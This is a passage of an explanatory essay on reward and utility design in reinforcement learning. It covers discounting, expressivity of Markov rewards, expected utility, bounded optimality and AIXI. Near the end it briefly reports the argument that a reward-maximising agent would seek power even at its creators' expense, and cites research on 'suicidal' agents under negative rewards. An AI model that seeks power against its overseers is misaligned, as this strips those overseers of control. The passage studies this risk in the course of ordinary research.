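Discounting and averaging can also lead to different behaviour. Poole and Mackworth describe Sam, who decides each weekend whether to party or relax. When Sam is healthy, partying earns 10 and leaves a 70% chance of being healthy the next weekend, while relaxing earns 7 and leaves a 95% chance. When Sam is sick, partying earns 2 and leaves a 10% chance of recovery, while relaxing earns 0 and leaves a 50% chance. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. That policy averages 6.25 per weekend in the long run, but always relaxing averages 6.36. Always relaxing is also the best policy under discounting once the factor exceeds about 0.968.

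Whether to discount becomes an ethical question when the steps are generations of people. Fonseca describes the dilemma that Koopmans's work exposed. With discounting, a planner could justify environmental damage whose effects appear only in the very distant future. Without it, a planner could justify ruining one generation for a tiny gain to every later one, since endless tiny gains add up to more than any finite loss. This second problem disappears if the number of generations is finite, because a plain sum then gives each generation the same weight and a small enough gain per generation doesn't outweigh the loss.

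### Whether scoring runs ensures a long-term view

Scoring whole runs allows a long-term view but does not guarantee one. If the score is a discounted sum of rewards, the discount factor determines how much later steps count. A factor of 1 counts all steps equally, while a factor of 0 counts only the first reward. Run scores would also be short-sighted if they came from human judges who considered only the next few seconds.

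A number attached to a single state can also reflect the distant future. The starting square's long-term value of 0.705 reflects every run that could follow under the best policy. A robot that knows these values can act well by looking just one step ahead and choosing the action with the highest average value. Such numbers are difficult for a designer to write down directly, as Wooldridge and colleagues say, but on the grid the designer supplies only the three rewards and a rule for adding them up, and the computer works out the values.

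### Finding out which action earned the score

Scoring whole runs makes learning by trial and error harder, because the score arrives only at the end. Suppose moves always succeed, and the designer stops each run after five moves and scores it 1 if the robot has reached the +1 exit and 0 otherwise. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, and only the two routes described earlier score 1. An agent that moves at random therefore gets a 0 in 511 out of 512 runs on average. It can't tell from a 0 whether it went wrong at the first move or only at the last. On the slippery grid, a 1 is ambiguous too, since the robot may have chosen badly and been lucky.

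Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Step rewards reduce it but don't remove it. The robot loses 0.04 on every ordinary square whether it moves toward the exit or away from it, and the reward that matters most still comes at the end.

Long-term values let the agent judge an action before the run is over. At the start of the slippery grid, moving up leads to squares with an average value of 0.746, and moving right leads to squares with an average value of 0.671. Moving right therefore lowers the robot's expected score by about 0.075, even if that particular run turns out well. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make the general point in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, that an agent needs state-dependent values to credit single actions accurately for their long-term consequences.

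The agent has to estimate these values from many runs, which works only if it repeatedly meets the same or similar states. The grid has only nine ordinary squares to learn about. In Tileworld, the state also has to include the two counters, so the agent needs more experience. If the designer scores each run separately and the scores follow no pattern, the state has to contain the whole run so far. The agent then almost never returns to a state it has seen before, and what it learns from one run is of little use in the next.

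## A world with two successive choices: when run scores reduce to step rewards

On the grid, the designer set the step rewards first, and adding them up gave each run's score. A designer can also start with the run scores and look for step rewards that add up to them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a very small world to study when such rewards exist. The agent takes either the left or right branch, and both lead to the same middle state. There it chooses left or right again, which ends the run. The four possible runs are LL, LR, RL and RR.

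Suppose a run scores 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they don't. For example, a traveller packs either skis or a swimsuit, goes to the airport, and boards a flight to the mountains or the coast. The state at the airport includes the traveller's location but not the contents of the suitcase.

Let a and b be the rewards for going left and right at the first choice, and c and d the rewards for going left and right at the second. They have to satisfy four equations:

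- LL: a + c = 1
- RR: b + d = 1
- LR: a + d = 0
- RL: b + c = 0

Adding the equations for LL and RR gives a + b + c + d = 2. Adding the other two gives a + b + c + d = 0. They can't both be true, so no such rewards exist. A discount factor doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same proportion in all four runs.

If the agent makes both choices itself, this may do no harm. A reward of 1 for each left turn leads it to LL, which has a perfect score. But suppose someone else packs the suitcase based on a coin toss. An agent that sees only the present state then has the right luggage half the time, whichever flight it boards, while an agent that remembers what was packed can choose the matching flight every time. As in Tileworld, the designer can solve the problem by adding memory to the state, here a single entry for what is in the suitcase.

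### Three conditions on preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow any scores for the four runs. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh identify three further conditions, each stronger than the one before, that give the scores a simpler form.

The weakest condition is memorylessness. The designer's preference between two lotteries over futures that start from the same state must not depend on what happened before that state. The traveller's task violates this condition because the mountains are better with skis and the coast is better with a swimsuit.

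Preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if every step t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where t·τ is the run that starts with t and continues with τ, and an empty run has a utility of 0. The score of a run is then r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃ + …. Ordinary discounting is the special case in which every multiplier is the same number γ.

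The proof uses the fact that utility functions representing the same preferences can differ only in scale and zero point. Under memorylessness, putting t in front of every future leaves the preferences between those futures unchanged. The utilities with and without t can therefore differ only by a change of scale, m(t), and a shift of the zero point, r(t).

A courier's job shows why the multiplier is necessary. The courier first chooses between a van, which holds two crates, and a motorbike, which holds one. The courier then chooses between a depot where each crate is worth 2 and a depot where each is worth 1. The runs score 4 and 2 with the van, and 2 and 1 with the motorbike. The first depot is better with either vehicle, so the preferences can be memoryless. But choosing it gains 2 points with the van and only 1 with the motorbike, whereas a fixed reward for that choice would add the same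 amount with both. Multipliers can reproduce these scores. The depots earn 2 and 1, and the choice of vehicle earns nothing but multiplies the depot's reward by 2 for the van and by 1 for the motorbike.

A designer who only ranks the four runs might not notice the problem. Giving 1 point for the van, 1 for the better depot and 0 for the alternatives produces totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which are in the right order. The totals go wrong when results are uncertain. With the original scores, a coin toss between the best and worst runs has an expected utility of 2.5, which is better than a certain score of 2. With the totals, the same toss has an expected utility of 1, the same as either middle run.

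Additivity is the condition that lets a run's score be a plain sum of step rewards. It requires that the past not affect how much better one future is than another. Suppose two lotteries each contain, with the same probability, a future that follows the same opening. Replacing that opening in both lotteries with another that leads to the same state must not change the preference between them.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that this axiom is somewhat difficult to interpret, but for the four runs here we only need to check whether a coin toss between LL and RR is exactly as good as a coin toss between LR and RL. Both tosses give an even chance of each first choice and of each second choice, so if runs are scored by adding rewards, both must have the same expected utility. The courier's tosses are worth 2.5 and 2, and the traveller's are worth 1 and 0, so both tasks fail this test. If the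 designer is indifferent between the tosses, rewards that add up to the four scores always exist.

Path-obliviousness, the strongest condition, means that only the first and last states of a run matter. If the agent can reach every state from some starting state, the utility of a run from s to s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ gives each state a number. This makes φ a state utility, so the designer can score states instead of whole runs. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess and tennis as activities of this kind. In diving and gymnastics, by contrast, judges score the whole performance.

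In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, these conditions greatly reduce how many numbers the designer has to supply:

| Condition, besides the four axioms | Score of a run | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any run utility | Up to 102.4 million for runs of five steps |
| Memorylessness | Rewards with multipliers | 800 |
| Additivity | Sum of rewards | 400 |
| Path-obliviousness | Utility of the last state minus utility of the first | 10 |

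Memorylessness also makes it easier to choose actions. If every policy has a well-defined long-run value, at least one best policy depends only on the present state.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes".

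The hypothesis is true if a goal is a policy that specifies one action for each state. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the specified action and −1 for any other. But to write down these rewards, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state, and could program those actions directly.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a more demanding test, in which the rewards must rank all policies in the order the designer prefers. They use it because training in a complex environment often fails to find the best policy, so the rewards also need to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

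### Tasks that no step reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. For each, they prove that there are tasks that no reward depending only on the latest step can express.

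One example is a robot on a grid that may choose any direction but must then keep moving in it. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If the state records only the robot's position, no step rewards make all four of these policies better than every other policy.

The reason is easier to see in a world with two states and two actions, where the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Two policies are acceptable. If both are optimal, each action must be optimal in each state. An agent that uses the same action in both states would then also be optimal, although it fails the task.

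Step rewards can express some tasks only if the acceptable policies don't all have to score the same. Suppose the agent may do anything except use the second action in both states. Any rewards that make the three acceptable policies equally good also make the fourth just as good. However, a slightly lower reward for the second action puts the fourth policy below the other three.

Abel and colleagues also provide a method that finds suitable rewards or shows that none exist. For each policy, it calculates the agent's expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that state. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard algorithms can solve a system of such inequalities efficiently.

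This method requires a finite environment that the designer knows. The designer can also use it to look for one set of rewards that works in several environments, but such a set may not exist even if the task is possible in each environment separately. A designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose suitable rewards.

To find out how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets were impossible to express, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks are artificial, we can't infer from the proportions how often the problem arises in practice, but the results suggest that it isn't limited to a few contrived examples.

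They also tried designed rewards on Russell and Norvig's grid, with a different chance of slipping. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the −1 exit. Over 50 runs, an agent trained on the designed rewards quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual rewards, the agent's final policy differed slightly from both on average, because those rewards make other behaviour optimal.

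### Discounting that depends on the step

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) describes a task that needs a changing discount factor. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

Pitis also assigns values to four routes on which the agent jumps down. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the best policy give two of the three paths values of −30 and −20, which are both wrong and put the two paths in the wrong order. He shows that every fixed discount factor below 1 fails if the state records only which path the agent is on.

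These values are still consistent with his seven axioms. Four are versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the others concern plans over time. For example, an agent's preference between two plans must be the same before and after it takes the action that comes first in both. Pitis applies the axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy, and assumes that earlier events don't affect preferences between these pairs. He derives the equation

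U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where aΠ means taking action a and then following policy Π, and E is the average over the possible next states s′. The factor Γ can differ between states and actions. It can even exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less and less.

A fixed discount factor can still produce the right behaviour. Pitis proves that for any fixed factor below 1, exactly one set of rewards keeps the best policy and gives its actions their true values. But these rewards can misrank worse policies. This happens in the courier's job even without discounting. The same construction gives 2 points for the van, 0 for the motorbike, and 2 or 1 for the depots, so the runs total 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best run keeps its score of 4, but taking the van to the worse depot now scores higher than taking the motorbike to the better one, although the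 designer values them equally.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out a similar condition for preferences between finite sequences of observations and actions. They don't assume that the latest observation contains everything needed to predict the next one. Their additional axiom requires that, for any step t and any lotteries A and B, the designer is indifferent between two mixtures:

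- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

This means that A's advantage over B counts γ(t) times as much after step t. Suppose step t is a ten-minute queue, γ(t) is 1, and a person is equally likely to have a wonderful day out or a dull one. If one of the two days has to start with the queue, the axiom requires the person not to care which. Someone who would rather queue before the dull day violates it.

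Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they can be represented by step rewards with discount factors γ(t) between 0 and 1. The courier's job meets this condition if the depots are worth 4 and 2 and taking the motorbike halves all later rewards. A factor of 1 at every step is equivalent to additivity, and allowing factors above 1 gives the memoryless case. The theorem settles the hypothesis only conditionally, because it specifies which preferences rewards can represent but gives no reason to think a designer's preferences are among them.

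Without the fifth axiom, each step's reward can still equal the change in the run's utility, as in the Tileworld table. That reward depends on the whole past, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also subtracts successive utilities to split a run score into step terms, assuming that each state identifies the whole run so far.

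### Risk and several objectives

A designer may prefer a reliable result to a higher average. In Skalse and Abate's example, a certain total of 5 is better than an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Scoring each run by the square root of its total can express this preference. The certain 5 then scores about 2.24, while the gamble scores about 1.66 on average.

But the best choice depends on the past. If the agent has already earned 100, the certain option scores √105, or about 10.25, while the gamble scores the average of √111 and √100, or about 10.27. The agent should therefore take the gamble, although it should have refused it at the start, which violates memorylessness. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no step rewards with a fixed discount factor can reproduce a curved function of the total.

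Multipliers can handle one important case. Economists often use the function 1 − e^(−αc), where c is the total and α sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. If the first step earns x and the rest earns y, then

1 − e^(−α(x + y)) = (1 − e^(−αx)) + e^(−αx)(1 − e^(−αy)).

This utility has the form r + mu, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αx) and a multiplier of e^(−αx). An agent with this utility makes the same choice between gambles however much it has already earned. Some attitudes to risk therefore need multipliers, while others require the agent to remember its past earnings.

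Skalse and Abate also study agents with several separate rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. They prove that if a single reward can rank policies as the designer does, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards can too. A designer who keeps the same states and discount factor therefore only needs to check weighted sums. The result is similar to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining several people's preferences.

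Suppose a robot serves two departments, and the designer judges each policy by the department that can expect fewer deliveries. One policy brings 4 deliveries to the first department and none to the second, another does the reverse, and a third brings 2 to each. The third is best, because its lower number is 2 instead of 0. But any weighted sum of the two departments' deliveries gives the third policy the average of the other two policies' scores, so it can't score higher than both, and no step reward can express the designer's preference.

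Skalse and Abate find the same problem, apart from a few degenerate cases, for three other rules:

- satisfying one objective first and using the next only to break ties
- counting how many objectives reach a set threshold
- maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold

### Tasks that run scores cannot express either

Run utilities can't express some of these rules either. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety rating at 0 or above. Careful driving earns 1 with a rating of 0, fast driving earns 3 with a rating of −1, and very slow driving earns nothing with a rating of +1. The company prefers careful driving to fast driving because fast driving breaks its rule.

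Now suppose the taxi drives very slowly half the time. Combining this with careful driving earns 0.5 on average, while combining it with fast driving earns 1.5 and has an average rating of 0. The company now prefers the combination with fast driving, which violates the independence axiom, so no run utility can represent its preferences, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints on averages can conflict with the axioms. A run utility can express the company's rule if it instead requires a rating of 0 or above on every run.

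*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying what an agent should do. Run utilities can express every ranking of policies that step rewards can, and some that step rewards can't. But they can't express the goal that a certain run should happen with a probability of at least 0.5, with no preference for a higher probability. If raising the probability from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the expected utility, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 improves it just as much.

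Some goals also conflict with the completeness axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Having no ranking of two options is different from ranking them equally, and a single number for each run can't represent that difference.

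Other tasks depend on what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. They prove that step rewards typically can't express tasks of this kind. A run records only what the agent did, so a designer scoring runs for this task also needs to know which moves were possible.

### The case for step rewards

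Despite these limits, Abel and colleagues give three good reasons for designers to use step rewards. They are the standard in reinforcement learning, and they describe immediate worth intuitively, like the cost of buying a solar panel. Rewards that depend on the whole past are also hard to learn, because the number of possible pasts grows quickly with the length of the run. Similarly, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has more to do with how they help computation than with how much they can express.

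A trick that Subramani and colleagues use in a proof shows why expressive power alone isn't enough. If the traveller's first choice earns 10 for left and 20 for right, and the second earns 1 for left and 2 for right, the four runs total 11, 12, 21 and 22. The designer can then get the desired scores by applying a function that turns 11 and 22 into 1 and the other totals into 0. With suitable rewards, this works for every run utility. But the function is the original list of run scores in another form, and it doesn't make a good policy easier to find.

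Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods they compare are impractical to optimise in general, though they don't test this. Their comparison covers only policies that depend on the present state and assumes a fixed discount factor. One of the 17 methods is the reward machine, which adds a finite memory to step rewards. For the traveller, this memory only needs to store whether the suitcase contains skis or a swimsuit, so in this case the extra expressive power adds very little difficulty.

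Recent papers use both approaches. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) represents a designer's preferences with discounted sums of rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also starts from such sums. It considers three runs, in which an agent succeeds, idles or crashes, and a lottery between success and a crash. The rewards and the discount factor determine whether the agent should idle or choose the lottery. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead gives each whole run a number without assuming that it is a sum of rewards, so that its model can include people whose preferences don't fit the reward hypothesis.

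## Two agents with uncertain results: weighting runs by their probability

A run utility gives a number to each run, but a designer has to choose an agent, and one agent can produce many different runs. To compare agents, the designer also needs to know how likely each run is. Payne (2013), in *COMP310 Multi-Agent Systems*, multiplies the probabilities of the single steps:

P(r | Ag, Env) = P(e₁ | e₀, α₀) × P(e₂ | e₁, α₁) × …

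Here Ag is the agent, Env is the environment, and P(e₁ | e₀, α₀) is the probability that action α₀ in state e₀ leads to state e₁. A run whose two steps have probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The formula assumes that each result depends only on the latest state and action, so the state of the door with the failing hinge would have to include how many times it has been opened.

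The expected utility of an agent is the sum, over all the runs it can produce, of each run's utility times its probability:

EU(Ag, Env) = Σ u(r) P(r | Ag, Env).

The optimal agent is the one for which this sum is highest.

### The course exercise

In Payne's first exercise, each agent acts once. Agent 1's run is worth 8 with probability 0.4 and 11 with probability 0.6. Agent 2's run is worth 70 with probability 0.1, 9 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.7. Their expected utilities are

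- agent 1: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 11 = 9.8
- agent 2: 0.1 × 70 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 × 10 = 15.8

so agent 2 is optimal. As Nebel and colleagues point out, an optimal agent does best only on average. If both agents run once, independently of each other, agent 1 gets the higher score 54% of the time, namely whenever it scores 11 and agent 2 misses the 70.

Agent 2's lead comes entirely from its rare run. If that run is worth x, agent 2 has an expected utility of 8.8 + 0.1x, which is more than agent 1's 9.8 only if x is more than 10. A designer who typed 7 instead of 70 would get 9.5 and choose agent 1. But the designer would choose agent 2 whether the run is worth 70 or 40, so it can sometimes be enough to know that a run is worth more than 10, without knowing its exact utility.

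The designer can check the score of 70 with the lottery questions described earlier. If 8 and 70 are the worst and best scores, a designer who scores a run 11 is indifferent between getting that run for certain and a gamble that gives the best run with probability 3/62, or about 5%, and the worst run otherwise. A designer who would accept this gamble only with a 50% chance of the best run should lower the best run's score from 70 to 14. Agent 2's lead then shrinks to 10.2 against 9.8.

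The probability of the rare run is also uncertain if the designer has to estimate it from trials. In 20 trials, there is a 12% chance that agent 2 never produces the rare run. The designer would then see only its other runs, which average about 9.78, just below agent 1's 9.8, and might well choose the wrong agent.

Payne's second exercise has runs of up to two steps, and the choice depends on a probability. Both agents take the same action in the starting state e₀, which leads to e₁ or e₂. Agent 1 can continue only from e₁ and agent 2 only from e₂. A run's score is the sum of the utilities of its steps. Agent 1 scores 11 if it passes through e₁ and 3 if it stops at e₂. Agent 2 scores 4 if it stops at e₁, and if it passes through e₂ it scores 6 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6. In Payne's solution, agent 1's expected utility is 7 and agent 2's is 5.26.

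In the exercise, however, the first action leads to e₁ with probability 0.5 when agent 1 takes it and 0.1 when agent 2 does. In the product formula, this probability depends only on the state and the action, so it should be the same for both agents. If it is 0.5, agent 1 has the higher expected utility (7 against 4.7), and if it is 0.1, agent 2 does (5.26 against 3.8). Agent 1 is better only if the probability is above about 0.26.

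### Rules other than the average

A designer might prefer to judge the agents by their worst run or by their chance of reaching a threshold. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the first exercise.

| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 9.8 | 15.8 | 2 |
| Worst run | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Chance of at least 9 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of at least 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 |
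| Chance of at least 11 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least 12 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |

Each rule involves an assumption about risk. For expected utility, the assumption depends on what the numbers measure. If they are dollars, ranking agents by the average assumes that the designer is risk-neutral, meaning that the designer cares only about the average payment. Someone who prefers a million dollars to a coin toss between two million and nothing is not risk-neutral. If the numbers are utilities that the designer worked out from lottery questions, averaging them adds no further assumption.

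The worst-case rule ignores probabilities. It would still favour agent 2 if agent 1 scored 8 in one run out of a million and a million in all the others. The rule violates the continuity axiom because no lottery between 70 and 8 is exactly as good as a certain 9. Such a lottery is worth 8 if there is any chance of getting the 8, and 70 otherwise. The rule makes more sense if the designer has no idea of the probabilities, or if an opponent chooses what happens.

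The threshold rule satisfies all four axioms, because it maximises expected utility with a score of 1 for every run that reaches the threshold and 0 for every other run. But with a threshold of 11, it treats 70 as no better than 11, and 10 as no better than 8. This makes it very cautious in some situations and reckless in others. It ranks no gamble above a certain 11, but it ranks a 1% chance of 11, with nothing otherwise, above a certain 10.

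The rule is also sensitive to the threshold. In the table, agent 1 comes out ahead only if the threshold is above 10 and at most 11. *Utility-Probability Duality* shows that the expected utility of a lottery, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the probability that its outcome exceeds a certain threshold. But this threshold has to be calculated from the utilities separately for each lottery, so a designer who sets a fixed target instead of utilities is generally using a different rule.

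### Scoring before or after averaging

A run often yields several quantities, such as cost and travel time, and the designer needs a function u to combine them into one score. The designer can either score each run and average the scores, or average each quantity over the runs and score the averages. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, call the first result "expected scalarised returns" and the second "scalarised expected returns". They note that most research on planning and learning with several objectives uses the second approach.

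If u is a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether we average before or after applying u, but for other functions the order can reverse a choice. Suppose an agent buying clothes values the number of different outfits it can make, so that x shirts and y pairs of trousers give u = x·y. One shop offers an even chance of 10 shirts and no trousers, or 10 pairs of trousers and no shirts. Another offers 4 of each for certain.

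- Scoring first, the uncertain shop is worth 0, because neither result makes a single outfit.
- Averaging first, it is worth 25, because the average purchase is 5 shirts and 5 pairs of trousers.
- The certain shop is worth 16 either way.

For a single trip, scoring first is clearly right, because no possible trip to the uncertain shop produces the 25 outfits. Averaging first also violates the independence axiom. Either purchase is worth 0 if it is certain, but a coin toss between the two is worth 25, even though the expected utility of a lottery can never be higher than the utility of its best outcome. The taxi company's limit on its average safety rating caused the same kind of problem.

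Rădulescu and colleagues recommend averaging first if the user will run the same policy many times and cares about the average result, and scoring first if every run matters. They illustrate this with commuters who can take a taxi, which costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, or a train, which costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. A commuter who can spend an average of 10 per trip over the month can take the taxi one day in three, but one who can spend at most 10 on any trip has to take the train every day.

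The number of repetitions needed depends on the task. If the agent keeps the clothes from every trip, n trips to the uncertain shop produce 25n(n − 1) outfits on average, and n trips to the certain shop produce 16n². The certain shop is better for two trips, by 64 to 50, but the uncertain one is better for three, by 150 to 144. A designer can get these answers by treating all the trips as one long run and scoring the clothes the agent has at the end, without averaging first.

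### Agents that need time to think

The optimal agent is the best of all possible functions from runs to actions, but many of these functions would take any machine too long to compute. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give the example of tournament chess. A program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but it would lose on time, since they estimate that the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

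Russell and Subramanian's solution is to search for the best program instead of the best actions. They assign a utility to each complete sequence of environment states. As in Wooldridge's definition of a bounded optimal agent, they consider only the programs that a given machine can run. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory, which is 2²⁶ bits, can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs. At least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules, although Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which.

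*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) distinguishes two main ways to account for limited resources: adding a penalty for the resources an agent uses, and looking for the best solution within a restricted class. Russell and Subramanian restrict the class to programs the machine can run. They don't need a separate penalty for computing time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A slow program therefore produces a different sequence of states, which the utility function can score lower. An automated mail sorter, for example, jams if it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives.

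A numerical example has three procedures for making a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and produces a decision worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and produces one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and produces one worth 0.7. The third is best without time pressure, but it can't finish before a 6-second deadline, so the second is best in that case.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three in order of speed is also worth 0.25. The machine then has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7, but the slowest procedure would finish only after 14 seconds, past the latest possible deadline. An agent designed without regard to computing time would choose the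 slowest procedure because it makes the best decisions, and would do worse than with the 5-second one.

Some computation is useful only later, for example when an agent works out a result it can reuse. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore compares complete continuations of the agent's activity, including the computation the agent uses to choose what to build and keep. This delay is another reason to score long stretches of behaviour instead of single decisions.

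### When the environment is unknown

The formula for expected utility requires the probabilities of the environment's responses, which a designer may not know. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter observes that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. He proposes an idealised agent, now known as AIXI, that takes every computable environment into account.

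AIXI gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. So an environment with a 10-bit description gets eight times the weight of one with a 13-bit description. The probability of a sequence of observations, given the agent's actions, is the weighted sum of its probabilities in the individual environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in this mixture of environments. As the agent gains experience, environments that predicted its observations badly lose influence.

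The first exercise can illustrate such a mixture. Suppose the designer thinks agent 2's rare run is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0, with the other two runs in the same proportion as before. Agent 2's expected utility is then halfway between 15.8 and 9.78, or about 12.8, which is still higher than agent 1's.

AIXI's utility is a sum of rewards that arrive together with its observations. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, says that people will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and that they want to dictate what is good and wrong. AIXI therefore doesn't need to know the utility function in advance, but someone still has to choose the rewards, and Cheeseman's question about where the numbers come from now applies to that person.

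No computer can run AIXI, because calculating its actions exactly would take an infinite amount of work. Hutter also describes a version, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to a length l and limits their computing time to t. AIXItl's computing time is of the order of t·2ˡ, so a length limit of 100 bits multiplies t by about 10³⁰. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper limit of a formal measure of intelligence, but notes that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. The measure is an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

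Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole interaction history, which is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. This is a run utility, except that it uses what the agent observes instead of the full state of the environment. They do this partly because an agent that maximises rewards would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form the rewards took. A utility function that users can specify may be safer, though they don't test this. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described agents that assign a utility between 0 and 1 to every finite history. Wyeth and Hutter also allow infinite histories.

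### Runs that the agent's beliefs leave unfinished

Scoring whole histories with AIXI's mixture raises a problem that doesn't occur with a single known environment, because the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1. For example, the mixture might assign 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other possible one, leaving 0.1 unassigned. This happens because the mixture includes programs that stop producing observations at some point, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all.

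Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing probability. In the first, it is the chance that the agent "dies" and the history ends there, so the designer must assign utilities to unfinished histories as well as complete ones. In the second, it represents ignorance about how the history continues. One can then consider every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations and use the lowest expected utility that results. This rule assumes the worst case only for the probability that the agent's beliefs leave unassigned.

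Their "perilous" environment makes the difference concrete. At each step the agent chooses action 1, which earns 1, or action 2, which earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives the first reward with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. If it earns nothing after its death, this policy is worth

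2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3,

so the safe action is better.

Under the worst-case interpretation, the dangerous action is better. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so in the worst continuation the agent considers, it keeps earning 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 then guarantees 1 at every step plus an extra 1 at every step the agent survives, for a total of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The rule is meant to be pessimistic, but it ignores the danger of death because death isn't among the continuations. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the worst continuation earns nothing, and both interpretations give 2/3.

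The zero point matters for the same reason. Suppose the actions earn −1 and −2 instead of 1 and 2, and death again earns 0. Always choosing action 1 is worth −1, and always choosing action 2 is worth −2/3. The agent prefers action 2, even though it earns less at each step, because death ends the losses. Wyeth and Hutter credit *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) with studying this suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. Adding the same constant to the utility of every complete history never changes which policy is best, but adding a constant to every step reward can, because longer histories then gain more than shorter ones.

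Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. But the worst-case interpretation has a mathematical advantage. If the utility function can be approximated from below, an algorithm can produce rising estimates that approach a policy's value. This is generally impossible under the death interpretation when some rewards are negative.

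When histories never end, there may be no best policy. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Acting one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

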